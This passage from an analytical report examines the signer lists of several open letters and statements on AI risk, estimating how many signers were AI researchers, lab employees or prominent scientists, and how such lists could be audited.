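The audit is still informative if ten people don't reply, but with 120 missing, the worst case is so bad that the audit rules out hardly anything. That worst case, in which everyone who didn't reply was invented, is implausible, but the optimistic assumption isn't safe either. False names should be more common among people who don't reply, because a professor with a staff page is easy to find and probably real, while an invented person has no staff page and can't reply. Writing to the addresses on the form would produce more replies, but some might come from impostors.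 Following up a smaller sample persistently, by telephone and through employers, would be better than sending one email to thousands of people.

An auditor would also have to allow for honest mistakes, because someone who signed in 2023 but has forgotten it, or now regrets it, may deny it in good faith.

Pacing the Frontier would be easier to audit in one respect, because its list is short. If an auditor drew 300 of the 867 named signers at launch and all of them confirmed, the auditor could conclude with the same level of confidence that at most seven of the 867 names were false. But the named signers make up only about three-quarters of the list. An auditor could test the 267 anonymous entries only if the organisers still had those signers' identities and the signers agreed to share them.

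Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of any of the four statements. The organisers could commission one without publishing anything new about their signers, because the auditor would need to report only how many people it contacted, how many replied and how many denied signing.

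## How many signers of the public statements were AI researchers?

Even a perfect audit would show only that the signers are real people who agreed to the text, not whether they know anything about AI. Of the three statements open to the public, only the extinction statement allows a count of AI researchers, because the Center for AI Safety published a category beside almost every name. By its labels, 45% of the signers are AI scientists, though a narrow enough definition lowers that figure to 18%. The Future of Life Institute has announced impressive groups of signers for the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, but those groups don't provide a count of AI researchers.

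### Chief executives and professors on the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute claimed in its FAQ that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed the pause letter. This is the nearest thing to a breakdown of the letter's signers, but the institute did not give the professors' fields or explain how it sorted the entries. It may have just searched the job titles people typed into the form.

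Not all the professors who signed were AI researchers. *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (Losey, 2023) reproduced part of the list on 29 March, with the signers' titles. Some of the professors on it work on AI, such as Richard Dazeley, professor of artificial intelligence and machine learning at Deakin University, and Rada Mihalcea, who directs the AI lab at the University of Michigan. But at least a dozen are professors of physics or astronomy, and others teach chemistry, law, molecular evolution or experimental psychology. A chemist can have a sensible opinion about pausing AI training, but not the expert opinion on AI that many readers will have understood "1,500 professors" to mean.

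Signers' job titles often don't name a field. Tom Lenaerts of the Université Libre de Bruxelles and Joshua Greene of Harvard both appear only as "Professor". Lenaerts is an AI researcher and Greene is a psychologist, but a search of job titles would return both or neither.

The title "chief executive" is even weaker evidence that a signer was a researcher, since anyone who registers a company can use it. The chief executives in Losey's copy include Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, whose companies were building AI. They also include Craig Peters of the picture agency Getty Images and the head of a firm called datafree.ai, whose listed distinction is a student prize. Running an AI organisation doesn't make someone a researcher either. Valérie Pisano signed as chief executive of Mila, one of the world's best-known AI research centres, and when she later signed the extinction statement, the Center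 for AI Safety did not class her as an AI scientist.

The two categories also leave out many people who do AI research for a living. Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar signed as research scientists at DeepMind, and Jaromír Janisch as a doctoral student in AI in Prague. None of them is a professor or a chief executive. So the number of AI researchers who signed could be higher or lower than 1,500.

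Dividing 1,500 by the letter's total of 31,810 gives just under 5%, which is probably too low an estimate of the share of signers who were professors. The institute first published its FAQ when the letter was days old, and the total is from August 2026. More professors probably signed in between, but nobody has said how many.

Later writers have made vaguer claims. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, says that "thousands of researchers" signed the public letters of 2023. This could well be true if it means researchers in any field, but the institute's figures can't show that it is true of AI researchers. The paper also calls both 2023 texts "the Pause letters", although the extinction statement doesn't ask for a pause and has a very different list of signers.

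The institute has published a more useful split before, one that separates researchers from other signers. Its Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from a 2017 conference, were signed by 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people, so about 31% of the signers were researchers. That figure also depends on who counted as a researcher.

### The labels on the extinction statement

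The fullest known copy of the extinction statement's list of signers dates from 4 October 2024 and has 689 names. The Center for AI Safety put 310 of them (45%) under "AI Scientists" and 377 (55%) under "Other Notable Figures". The other two have no label: Yannis Tsividis, an electrical engineer at Columbia University, and Brian Tse, who runs the organisation Concordia.

Going by the titles beside their names, about 150 of the 310 AI scientists held academic posts, and another 16 were emeritus or retired. About 130 worked for companies. Most of the remaining 14 or so worked at nonprofits, including Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety itself.

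The other 377 vary widely in field and prominence. About 25 have philosophy in their academic titles and 18 have physics or astronomy. Some are public figures, like the Apollo 9 astronaut Russell Schweickart. Others are not widely known, including a consultant in palliative medicine in Coventry and the chief information officer of the company Belmark.

Visitors to the page may now get a different impression, because the Center for AI Safety listed many of the best-known researchers who signed first. Of the 50 names still displayed in January 2026, the Center labels 29 (58%) as AI scientists.

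The launch announcement also concentrated on eminent researchers. Its headline was "Top AI Scientists Warn", and the Center for AI Safety pointed out that the signers included both authors of the standard AI textbook, two authors of the standard deep learning textbook and the two most cited computer scientists. The Center also openly stated that philosophers, climate scientists and others had signed. This is good evidence that the list includes some of the most distinguished people in the field, but it reveals little about the other few hundred signers. For example, the announcement mentioned AI professors from Chinese universities, but the 2024 copy of the list has only four AI scientists with academic posts in mainland China, even counting Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

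### Who counts as an "AI scientist"?

The label seems to be partly self-reported. In a printed copy of the page from 2024, the Center for AI Safety's sign-up form asks for a name, work email, title and affiliation, and then offers the category "I am an AI scientist". The center could overrule the answer, and it probably chose the label itself for the first signers, whom it approached directly. But for people who signed through the form, the center seems to have usually accepted what they ticked.

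This would explain some odd results. Angie French, director of marketing science at Meta, is listed as an AI scientist, while Tomas Pfister, head of AI research at Google Cloud, is listed as an "other notable figure". Noah Siegel at DeepMind and Mayank Daswani at Google are both senior research engineers, but only Siegel is listed as an AI scientist. These differences seem more likely to come from some signers ticking a box and others missing it than from any policy.

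The labels are more consistent for the famous signers. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis are labelled AI scientists, although both run companies. Sam Altman, who also runs one, and Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer, are not. This seems to be because Amodei and Hassabis were researchers before they were executives, whereas Altman and Murati made their names by managing the work. Microsoft's two senior signers fit the same pattern, since its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, has the label and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, does not. This is a reasonable place to draw the line if an AI researcher is someone who does or publishes research in the field, and if past research counts.

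A great reputation in computer science isn't enough to put a signer in the center's scientist category. The center listed Martin Hellman and Joseph Sifakis under "Other Notable Figures", although both have won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. Hellman won it for work on cryptography and Sifakis for methods of proving that computer systems behave as designed. Yet the center's launch announcement, under a headline about AI scientists, counted Hellman among "three Turing Award winners", so a reader who didn't check the list could easily take him for an AI expert. At least a dozen academics in computing are also outside the scientist category, including James Mickens of Harvard and Mehran Sahami, who chaired computer science at Stanford.

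Some signers work in more than one field, so whether they count as AI researchers depends on which part of their career one looks at. Max Tegmark signed the pause letter as a professor of physics. Two months later he signed the extinction statement with a title that mentions MIT's Center for AI and Fundamental Interactions, and that statement lists him as an AI scientist. Both descriptions are accurate. Scott Aaronson, best known for his work on quantum computing, is also listed as an AI scientist. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, is listed as an "other notable figure", although she holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post funded under Canada's national AI programme. Jeff Clune, Daniel Roy and Foutse Khomh hold the same kind of chair and are listed as AI scientists.

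### Stricter definitions

Counting only people with a current research post in AI would first exclude the 16 emeritus and retired scientists. That lowers the share of AI researchers only slightly, to 43%, but it removes Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Barto, who did more to create the modern field than almost anyone else on the list. Requiring a current post is sensible for identifying who knows what the newest systems can do, but makes less sense for identifying who understands how machines learn.

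About 105 of the company employees with the label have titles that indicate research or technical work, such as "Research Scientist" or "Member of Technical Staff". Counting only these people leaves out French and two directors, one of product management and one of user experience. It also leaves out Amodei and Hassabis, who are listed as chief executives, and several people listed only as co-founders, including Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. Anyone familiar with their work would call Olah and Kaplan AI researchers, so a rule based on titles wrongly includes some people and wrongly leaves out others.

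Academics are harder to classify by title. About 20 have a title that mentions AI, machine learning or something close to it, and only four have the words "machine learning": Frank Hutter, Michael Osborne, Atılım Güneş Baydin and Christoph Lampert. These counts are too low because people who study machine learning tend to be professors of computer science. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt are all left out for this reason. Philosophers usually name their field in their titles, so counting by the words "machine learning" makes philosophers look about six times as common on the list as academics in machine learning.

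Counting only the explicit titles gives about 125 people, or 18% of the list, which is clearly too low. If every current academic with the label does AI research, adding all 150 of them to the 105 company staff gives about 255, or 37%. That is probably a little too high, since the 150 include a professor of planetary computing and a few medical researchers. But the count also omits the co-founders and everyone at a nonprofit, so the errors partly cancel out.

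| Who counts as an AI researcher | Number | Share of 689 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone labelled "AI Scientists" | 310 | 45% |
| The same, without emeritus and retired scientists | 294 | 43% |
| Company research and technical staff with the label, plus all current academics with it | About 255 | 37% |
| Company research and technical staff with the label, plus academics whose titles mention AI or a close equivalent | About 125 | 18% |

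Mislabelled people such as Pfister hardly affect these figures, since moving half a dozen of them into the scientist column would add less than one percentage point. The figures depend much more on how one classifies the professors of computer science. Settling that would require looking up the publications of 150 people, which would take a few days. Until someone does, a fair summary is that somewhat under half of the signers have worked in AI research, and perhaps a third or more were doing so when they signed.

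### Scientists, princes and pop stars on the superintelligence statement

The organisers of the superintelligence statement wanted a broad coalition and got one. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* reported about 800 signers at launch. Fortune (2025) and The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* both reported more than 1,000, whom The Decoder described as "experts and public figures". The reporters may have looked at the page at different times. Nobody reported how many signers were experts and how many were public figures.

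The institute and the press featured signers from many fields. The AI scientists included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao. Hardin's press release for the institute also named the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The politicians and officials included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Steve Bannon, a long-time ally of Donald Trump; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. Richard Branson and Steve Wozniak signed, as did the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the musician will.i.am, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. By the time almost 65,000 people had signed, the list also included seven former members of Congress and the singer Kate Bush, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

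The institute counted five Nobel laureates among the signers at launch and eight in its later newsletter. The press release names Frank Wilczek and John Mather, who won for physics, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn. Hinton is presumably the fifth. Of these, only Hinton won for work on AI. Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the 2017 Peace Prize, but the prize went to the campaign rather than to her. Laureates in other subjects are evidence that clever and accomplished people are worried, and Fihn knows more than most about campaigning to prohibit a technology, but none of them should be counted as AI experts.

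This mix isn't necessarily a weakness, because the statement demands strong public support before anyone lifts the prohibition, and celebrities and clergy are relevant to that demand. They also bring the statement to people who have never heard of Bengio. But quoting the total number of signers as a measure of expert concern is misleading.

### Why a longer list can have a smaller share of experts

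The institute was already reporting more than 15,000 signatures on the day it launched the superintelligence statement. Because few members of the public are AI researchers, they very likely made up a smaller share of the people who signed after seeing the statement on the news than of the group the organisers had recruited in private.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that 300 of the first 1,000 signers were AI researchers, and that one in 200 of the people who signed later was too. If *N* is the total number of signers, the share of AI researchers is

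(300 + 0.005 × (*N* − 1,000)) / *N*.

At launch, AI researchers make up 30% of signers. At the institute's larger total of 134,015, there would be about 965 AI researchers, more than three times as many as at launch, but their share would have dropped to 0.7%. As the list grows, the first group has less effect on the overall share, which approaches the share among later signers, here 0.5%.

The share of signers who are AI researchers can fall without researchers losing interest, and the total can grow without more of them joining. If only 1% of the pause letter's 31,810 signers were AI researchers, that would be about 318 people, slightly more than the 310 AI scientists on the extinction statement. The pause letter might therefore have attracted more AI researchers even though they made up a much smaller share of its signers. The number of researchers is useful for judging how many were willing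 to sign, while their share shows how closely the total reflects that number.

### How to count the signers of a long list

Researchers have analysed the signers of open letters in other fields much more carefully. *Comparing demographics of signatories to public letters on diversity* (2019) examined three letters in mathematics, with 621, 680 and 210 signers. The researchers excluded the six people who had signed both of the first two letters and put each of the other 1,425 signers in one of four groups, so no one was counted twice. One group was the 74 people who had signed both the second and third letters.

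The researchers then inferred each signer's gender and ethnicity. Among the 615 people who had signed only the first letter, they inferred that 50.7% were women and 48.9% were men. Such inferences can be wrong about individuals but should be good enough to compare large groups. Over 95% of the original signers worked in higher education, and for these the study also recorded their type of institution, role and academic field. The study treated the signers, not all mathematicians, as the population for its statistical tests.

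The same approach would work for the extinction statement with little change. Nearly every entry has a name, a job title and an institution, and 689 people is about half as many as the mathematics study covered. Looking up each signer's publications would replace the center's labels with a definition anyone could check.

A random sample would be enough for the two longer lists. If a researcher looked up 400 randomly chosen names from the pause letter, the estimated share of AI researchers would have a margin of error of at most about five percentage points at 95% confidence, or about two points if the share were near 5%. The researcher should report people who could not be traced as a separate group. They are less likely to be AI researchers, so leaving them out would overstate the share.

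The table sets out what the published figures and the signers' listed titles can establish about each statement.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total used here | 31,810 (3 August 2026) | 689 (4 October 2024) | 71,390 (26 July 2026) or 134,015 (3 August 2026) |
| AI researchers, by the organiser's count or label | Unknown | 310 (45%) | Unknown |
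| AI researchers with a current post, judged by title | Unknown | About 125 to 255 (18% to 37%) | Unknown |
| Groups the organiser has counted | Over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors | "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures" | Eight Nobel laureates and seven former members of Congress |
| Experts and public figures at launch | Unknown | More than 260 (31 May 2023) | About 800 to more than 1,000, in press reports |
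| Breakdown by country | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Breakdown by gender | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

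## How many employees of AI companies signed?

Signatures from employees of frontier AI companies are of particular interest because these employees can see systems that outsiders may not see for months. Only a few are known to have signed the pause letter in 2023. By August 2026, more than 1,300 had signed Pacing the Frontier, though they include people in every kind of job, and two of their employers also endorsed the statement.

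### The statements of 2023 and 2025

Nobody has published a count of lab staff who signed the pause letter. The known signatories include three research scientists at DeepMind, and Perrigo found no OpenAI employee on the list at launch. Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did not. The online FAQ *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* lists Musk as the only leader of an AI company who signed, which overlooks Mostaque. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic later explained that he thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not work coherently as autonomous agents or carry out serious cyberattacks.

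Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had not signed the pause letter, but all three signed the extinction statement two months later. This was probably because the pause letter would have halted their own training runs, while the extinction statement asked nothing of their companies.

The same FAQ says that all the major AI company leaders supported the extinction statement, which is a slight overstatement. Meta's leaders, including Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, did not sign, although at least one Meta employee did. The number of lab staff who signed is also uncertain. Roughly 130 signatories are company employees labelled as AI scientists, but some of their companies do not build frontier models, and the label leaves out Altman and other executives.

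There is no count for the superintelligence statement either, and a random sample would be little help. If 200 of its 71,390 signers worked at frontier companies, a sample of 400 names would contain about one of them on average. Searching the whole list for company names would work better, if signers had listed their employers. Lab staff had more reason to hesitate over this statement than the others, because signing meant asking for a ban on something their employers were openly trying to build.

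### "A Right to Warn"

In June 2024 a much smaller group published a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its 13 signers were 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They wrote that the risks of AI range from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements prevent them from speaking.

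These signers risked more than a professor who signs an open letter. Quartz reported that OpenAI staff who refused to sign the company's confidentiality agreements lost their equity. OpenAI said it was removing some of the agreements' harsher terms, which the news site Vox had exposed. Quartz also reported that only seven of the 13 signers gave their names. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI.

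Platformer found the charges thin, though it noted that the confidentiality agreements might explain why. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also complained that such letters barely describe what safe development would look like in practice.

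That explanation is plausible. But if the best evidence is confidential, an employee can offer only a signature in its place, and outsiders have to decide how far to trust the signer. The 13 had at least taken a risk by signing, but they were far too few to show what most of their colleagues thought.

### Who signed Pacing the Frontier?

Two years later, hundreds of lab staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Its launch-day copy lists an employer for every signer, including the anonymous ones. The percentages of anonymous signers below come from counting entries in that copy and may be off by about a percentage point.

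| Employer | Signers at launch | Share of the list | Anonymous | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | About 24% | Endorsed the statement |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | About 18% | Endorsed the statement |
| Google | 191 | 17% | About 35% | No immediate reply to CNN |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | About 18% | Declined to comment |
| All others | 18 | 2% | About 17% | |
| Total | 1,134 | 100% | 24% | |

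Anthropic and OpenAI together account for three-quarters of the signers. A headline about employees of "leading AI companies" is accurate, but readers could easily assume the signers were spread more evenly across companies.

The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines are near the top of the list, along with OpenAI's chief research officer and five Anthropic co-founders, including Amodei. Altman and Hassabis are not there, although both had signed the extinction statement.

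Further down, the list includes account executives, recruiters, a labour economist and an associate general counsel at OpenAI, and a software engineer at Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality division. About a dozen entries, roughly 1% of the list, name a job in sales or recruiting, but the true number could be much higher because hundreds of signers gave no job title. The list can't show how many signers do AI research, both because of these missing titles and because Anthropic and OpenAI give their usual title, "Member of Technical Staff", to engineers as well as researchers.

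Thinking Machines has at least six signers and the startup Inherent has three, which is respectable for small companies. Other companies have few or none. Microsoft and Amazon have one signer each, and the French company Mistral has one, who is anonymous. One named signer works at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that hardly counts as a frontier company. Nobody from Musk's xAI signed, which thezvi called conspicuous. No Chinese developer seems to be represented, although the signers were asking for an international effort.

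An empty row is not evidence of a company's opinion. The organisers may have had no contacts at xAI, or its staff may have been more afraid to sign. Musk himself endorsed Amodei's call for slower progress that September, in a post that read, in full, "Dario is right" (quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

The list grew quickly for a few days. It had 1,224 signers a day after the launch, by thezvi's count, and 1,324 by 2 August. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signers, and he seems to have joined after the launch. But launch-day signers still make up 86% of the August total, so the list mostly reflects whom the organisers and their colleagues reached by the end of the first day.

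### What share of each company signed?

Andrew Trask, founder of the nonprofit OpenMined, estimated the share of each company's staff who had signed on the evening of the launch. He searched the statement's page for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the company's headcount on LinkedIn. The table shows his figures, which thezvi reproduced, beside shares based on the launch-day copy.

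| Company | Signers, by Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | Share using the launch-day copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Google / DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 4.0% |

Searching a page for a company's name may count some signers twice, because their employer appears beside their comment as well as their signature. The last column shows that this has little effect on the counts.

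The staff numbers are the less reliable part of these estimates. LinkedIn relies on profiles that people fill in themselves, so its counts can include contractors and former employees, and they miss employees who have no profile. None of the three companies seems to have published a headcount for that week. Anthropic's share would be 12% if it had 4,500 employees and 8% if it had 7,000.

Google's 1.9% is even less reliable, because the 10,219 appears to count only DeepMind's staff, while anyone at Google could sign. Most of the signers gave their employer as Google, and at least one, Toby Scales, is a security officer at Google Cloud. If half of the 199 signers work at DeepMind, about 1% of its staff signed. As a share of all Google employees, of whom there are roughly 180,000, the 199 are about 0.1%. The 1.9% is therefore best treated as an upper limit for DeepMind, assuming LinkedIn has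 not overcounted its staff.

Trask also counted everyone on the payroll, while most readers will want to know about the researchers. If *s* is the share of all staff who signed, *a* is the fraction of signers who are researchers and *b* is the fraction of staff who are, then the share of researchers who signed is

*s* × *a* / *b*.

Nobody outside the companies knows *a* or *b*. Suppose, purely as an example, that 90% of Anthropic's signers were researchers (*a*) but only half of its staff were (*b*). Then about 18% of its researchers signed, nearly twice Trask's 9.8%. The statement is about automating researchers' own work, so they were probably more likely to sign than sales staff, and the share of researchers who signed is probably higher than 9.8%. The gap may also be widening. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found a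 fast increase in openings for "go-to-market" roles, mostly sales, and *b* falls as the companies fill them.

Despite all these doubts, a larger share of employees signed at Anthropic than at OpenAI. OpenAI would match Anthropic's 9.8% only if it had about 3,570 employees, a third of the number LinkedIn shows. OpenAI's share is also higher than Google's if the comparison is with DeepMind, unless LinkedIn greatly overstates DeepMind's staff.

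Senior staff signed at much higher rates. thezvi noted that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed, and suspected the organisers had concentrated on them. Many of the nine-tenths of Anthropic's staff who didn't sign may never have seen the statement before it was published, so the lack of their signatures doesn't show that they opposed it.

Almost 400 Google employees had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", the February letter about military uses of AI, twice as many as signed Pacing the Frontier at launch. At OpenAI, fewer than a hundred employees signed the February letter, while 330 signed Pacing the Frontier. The letters' subjects may explain some of these differences, but so may the people who circulated them.

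### Inside knowledge or the company's own position?

Some employees reported things that outsiders could not have seen, which is a reason to take them seriously. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude at Anthropic, wrote in a comment that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments, and that this had significantly sped up progress. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, wrote his own code a year earlier and now only gives Claude instructions. Ethan Perez, who leads one of the company's alignment teams, described safety staff sprinting to prevent new risks every few months. These reports are more informative than a signature alone, though outsiders can't fully check them.

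Lab staff also have financial reasons to keep quiet. Many own shares in their employer, and a slowdown could make those shares worth less. The nearest thing to a test of how such interests affect staff came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The vast majority of its employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and Platformer observed that their equity would be worth millions under the more commercial company they preferred. Employees can evidently get most of their colleagues behind a demand that fits both their beliefs and their financial interests. For many signers of Pacing the Frontier, the two seem to conflict, which makes even 3% or 10% more impressive than it looks.

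But the statement asks for tools to slow AI down later, and preparing them costs little. Critics have long suspected large companies of wanting safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The Next Web reported this charge against Pacing the Frontier and rightly noted that nobody had proved the motive. It also quoted former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky: "It is their company. They could just stop."

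Sinofsky's objection applies much more to Amodei than to a recruiter who works for him, but it isn't decisive even for Amodei. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but any company that slows down alone falls behind. Someone in that position can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to go first. However, a company that only wanted to look responsible would give the same explanation, so refusing to go first doesn't show whether a company is sincere.

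The companies' endorsements are better evidence that signing was safe for at least some employees. Anthropic announced that it supported the petition and noted that its chief executive had signed. OpenAI said that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress, and that it hoped to help develop the means to do so. The day after the launch, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language. If so, the OpenAI employees who signed were not confronting their management. One of them, Jason Wolfe, began his comment by citing OpenAI's position on who should decide the pace of progress and saying that he strongly agreed with it.

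An employer's endorsement probably makes a signature weaker evidence that an employee is worried, because it makes it easier to sign out of loyalty or to fit in. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of worried employees and 2% of unworried ones would sign a statement their employer dislikes. Worried employees are then 15 times as likely to sign as unworried ones. If the employer's support raises those figures to 50% and 10%, more people sign, but worried employees are only five times as likely to do so. It is unclear how many employees signed out of loyalty or to fit in before the launch. The endorsements became public only with the statement, though staff may have already known that their leaders approved.

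Each signature from Meta therefore counts for more. On the day Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment on the statement when CNN asked. Google had not endorsed the statement either, and one of its employees, Swante Scholz, signed his name to the comment "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Neither company is known to have punished anyone for signing, so the risk of signing may have been smaller than it looked.

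Anonymity seems a poor measure of that risk, because the rates of anonymous signing don't match the endorsements. Google's staff were the most likely to withhold their names, as one would expect, but Anthropic's staff did so more often than Meta's, even though Anthropic's chief executive had signed and Meta's was attacking the whole discussion. Some people at Anthropic may have been more worried about strangers online or future employers than about their managers.

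Jacob Coxon, who signed on launch day while at Anthropic, resigned in September over his fears about AI and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He said his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives who sound sensible in the press admit in private that they are afraid. Giving up a job is much stronger evidence of sincerity than signing a statement that one's employer supports. Coxon's account of what executives believe is only one man's report, but it counts against the theory that they invented the danger for commercial gain. Days later, Amodei argued for slowing down the improvement of AI models, which the July statement was carefully worded not to demand.

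## How did the most prominent AI scientists divide?

Prominent scientists are worth hearing because their peers have already judged their work, which is not the reason for listening to lab staff. But the scientists disagreed with one another. Of 12 people who won the Turing Award for work on AI or wrote one of the field's standard textbooks, six signed the extinction statement, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The other six, including Yann LeCun, are not on the list.

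### Choosing the scientists before counting them

It is fairer to choose groups of scientists without regard to their views on AI risk and check every member, including those whose views are little known, than to pick individual names. A hand-picked list can make the field look alarmed, if it names Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, or calm, if it names LeCun, Andrew Ng and Melanie Mitchell.

Eight people alive in 2023 had won the Turing Award for AI work or would soon win it: Edward Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy (1994), Judea Pearl (2011), Bengio, Hinton and LeCun (2018), and Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton (2024). Three of the eight signed the extinction statement. Leslie Valiant, who won in 2010, is a borderline case because his theory of machine learning was only part of the work he won for. He isn't on the statement, so including him would make the count three of nine.

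A count of textbook authors can use the three books that the Center for AI Safety called standard when it launched the statement. Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the one on AI in general. Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and Aaron Courville wrote the one on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Sutton and Barto wrote the one on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Five of these seven authors signed, though the center announced only the number who signed and not the total. Christopher Bishop and Kevin Murphy wrote other widely used textbooks on machine learning, and neither is on the list of signatories. Including them would make the count five of nine.

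The table below uses better evidence for some statements than for others. For the extinction statement, it uses the October 2024 copy, which is good evidence of who signed but slightly weaker evidence of who didn't, because the copy ends with a "Show More" button. For the pause letter, it uses Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's repost of an early copy of the list. The repost is unofficial and repeats some names. "Not on the list" means that the person is not among its first 500 names, so a famous scientist could have signed later or appeared further down. For the superintelligence statement, the Future of Life Institute's announcements name only a few dozen signers, so "not named" is very weak evidence that someone didn't sign.

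| Scientist | Reason for inclusion | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Turing Award 2018, textbook | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Turing Award 2018 | Not on the list | Signed | Signed |
| Yann LeCun | Turing Award 2018 | Publicly opposed | Not on the list; publicly opposed to such warnings | Not named |
| Andrew Barto | Turing Award 2024, textbook | Signed | Signed | Not named |
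| Richard Sutton | Turing Award 2024, textbook | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not named |
| Judea Pearl | Turing Award 2011 | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not named |
| Edward Feigenbaum | Turing Award 1994 | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not named |
| Raj Reddy | Turing Award 1994 | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not named |
| Stuart Russell | Textbook | Signed | Signed | Signed |
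| Peter Norvig | Textbook | Not on the list | Signed | Not named |
| Ian Goodfellow | Textbook | Not on the list | Signed | Not named |
| Aaron Courville | Textbook | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not named |
| Known signers | | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 | At least 3 of 12 |

Six of the 12 scientists signed the extinction statement, which asked for nothing specific. Three of those six also signed the pause letter, and none of the other scientists did. The Center for AI Safety still displayed all six names in January 2026, so none of the six seems to have changed his mind enough to withdraw.

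Of the six who didn't sign, LeCun is an opponent, and Sutton's public views make his absence unsurprising. The other four, Feigenbaum, Reddy, Pearl and Courville, may have disagreed with the statement, ignored an email about it or never received one.

### Why the 2018 laureates split

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and journalists often call them the "godfathers" of AI. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that Hinton and Bengio were at the top of the extinction statement's list of signatories and that LeCun had not signed.

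Bengio has been the most consistent of the three. He signed the pause letter, and when the six months it called for were over, he wrote that the "groundswell of alarm" during that time was the correct reaction, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). By the time of the superintelligence statement, he was warning that the most advanced systems could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years.

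Hinton did not sign the pause letter in March 2023, when he was still working for Google. Meyer (2023) explained in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Hinton had held back from criticising any company while Google employed him. He had left by the time he signed the extinction statement. In interviews that May, he also said he had not signed the pause letter because Chinese researchers would carry on if American ones stopped.

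The first reason suggests that he might have signed if he had been free to, but the second suggests that he would have stayed off the list anyway. Either way, his absence in March didn't mean that he was unworried. The same caution applies to other company employees, such as Goodfellow, who was at Google DeepMind when he signed the extinction statement and may have had similar reasons to avoid the pause letter.

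Hinton later co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper in *Science* that the University of Oxford (2024) publicised just before an international summit on AI safety. He then signed the superintelligence statement, supporting much more than a six-month pause. This need not be a reversal, because a general prohibition, if governments could agree on one, would also bind Chinese developers and so avoid his objection to a halt in one country.

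LeCun had already disowned the false signature in his name on the pause letter and said that he disagreed with its premise. He didn't sign the extinction statement either. The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* pointed out that Meta, then his employer, had a policy of releasing its models openly. New safety rules might have threatened that policy, so his opinions were in line with his employer's interests.

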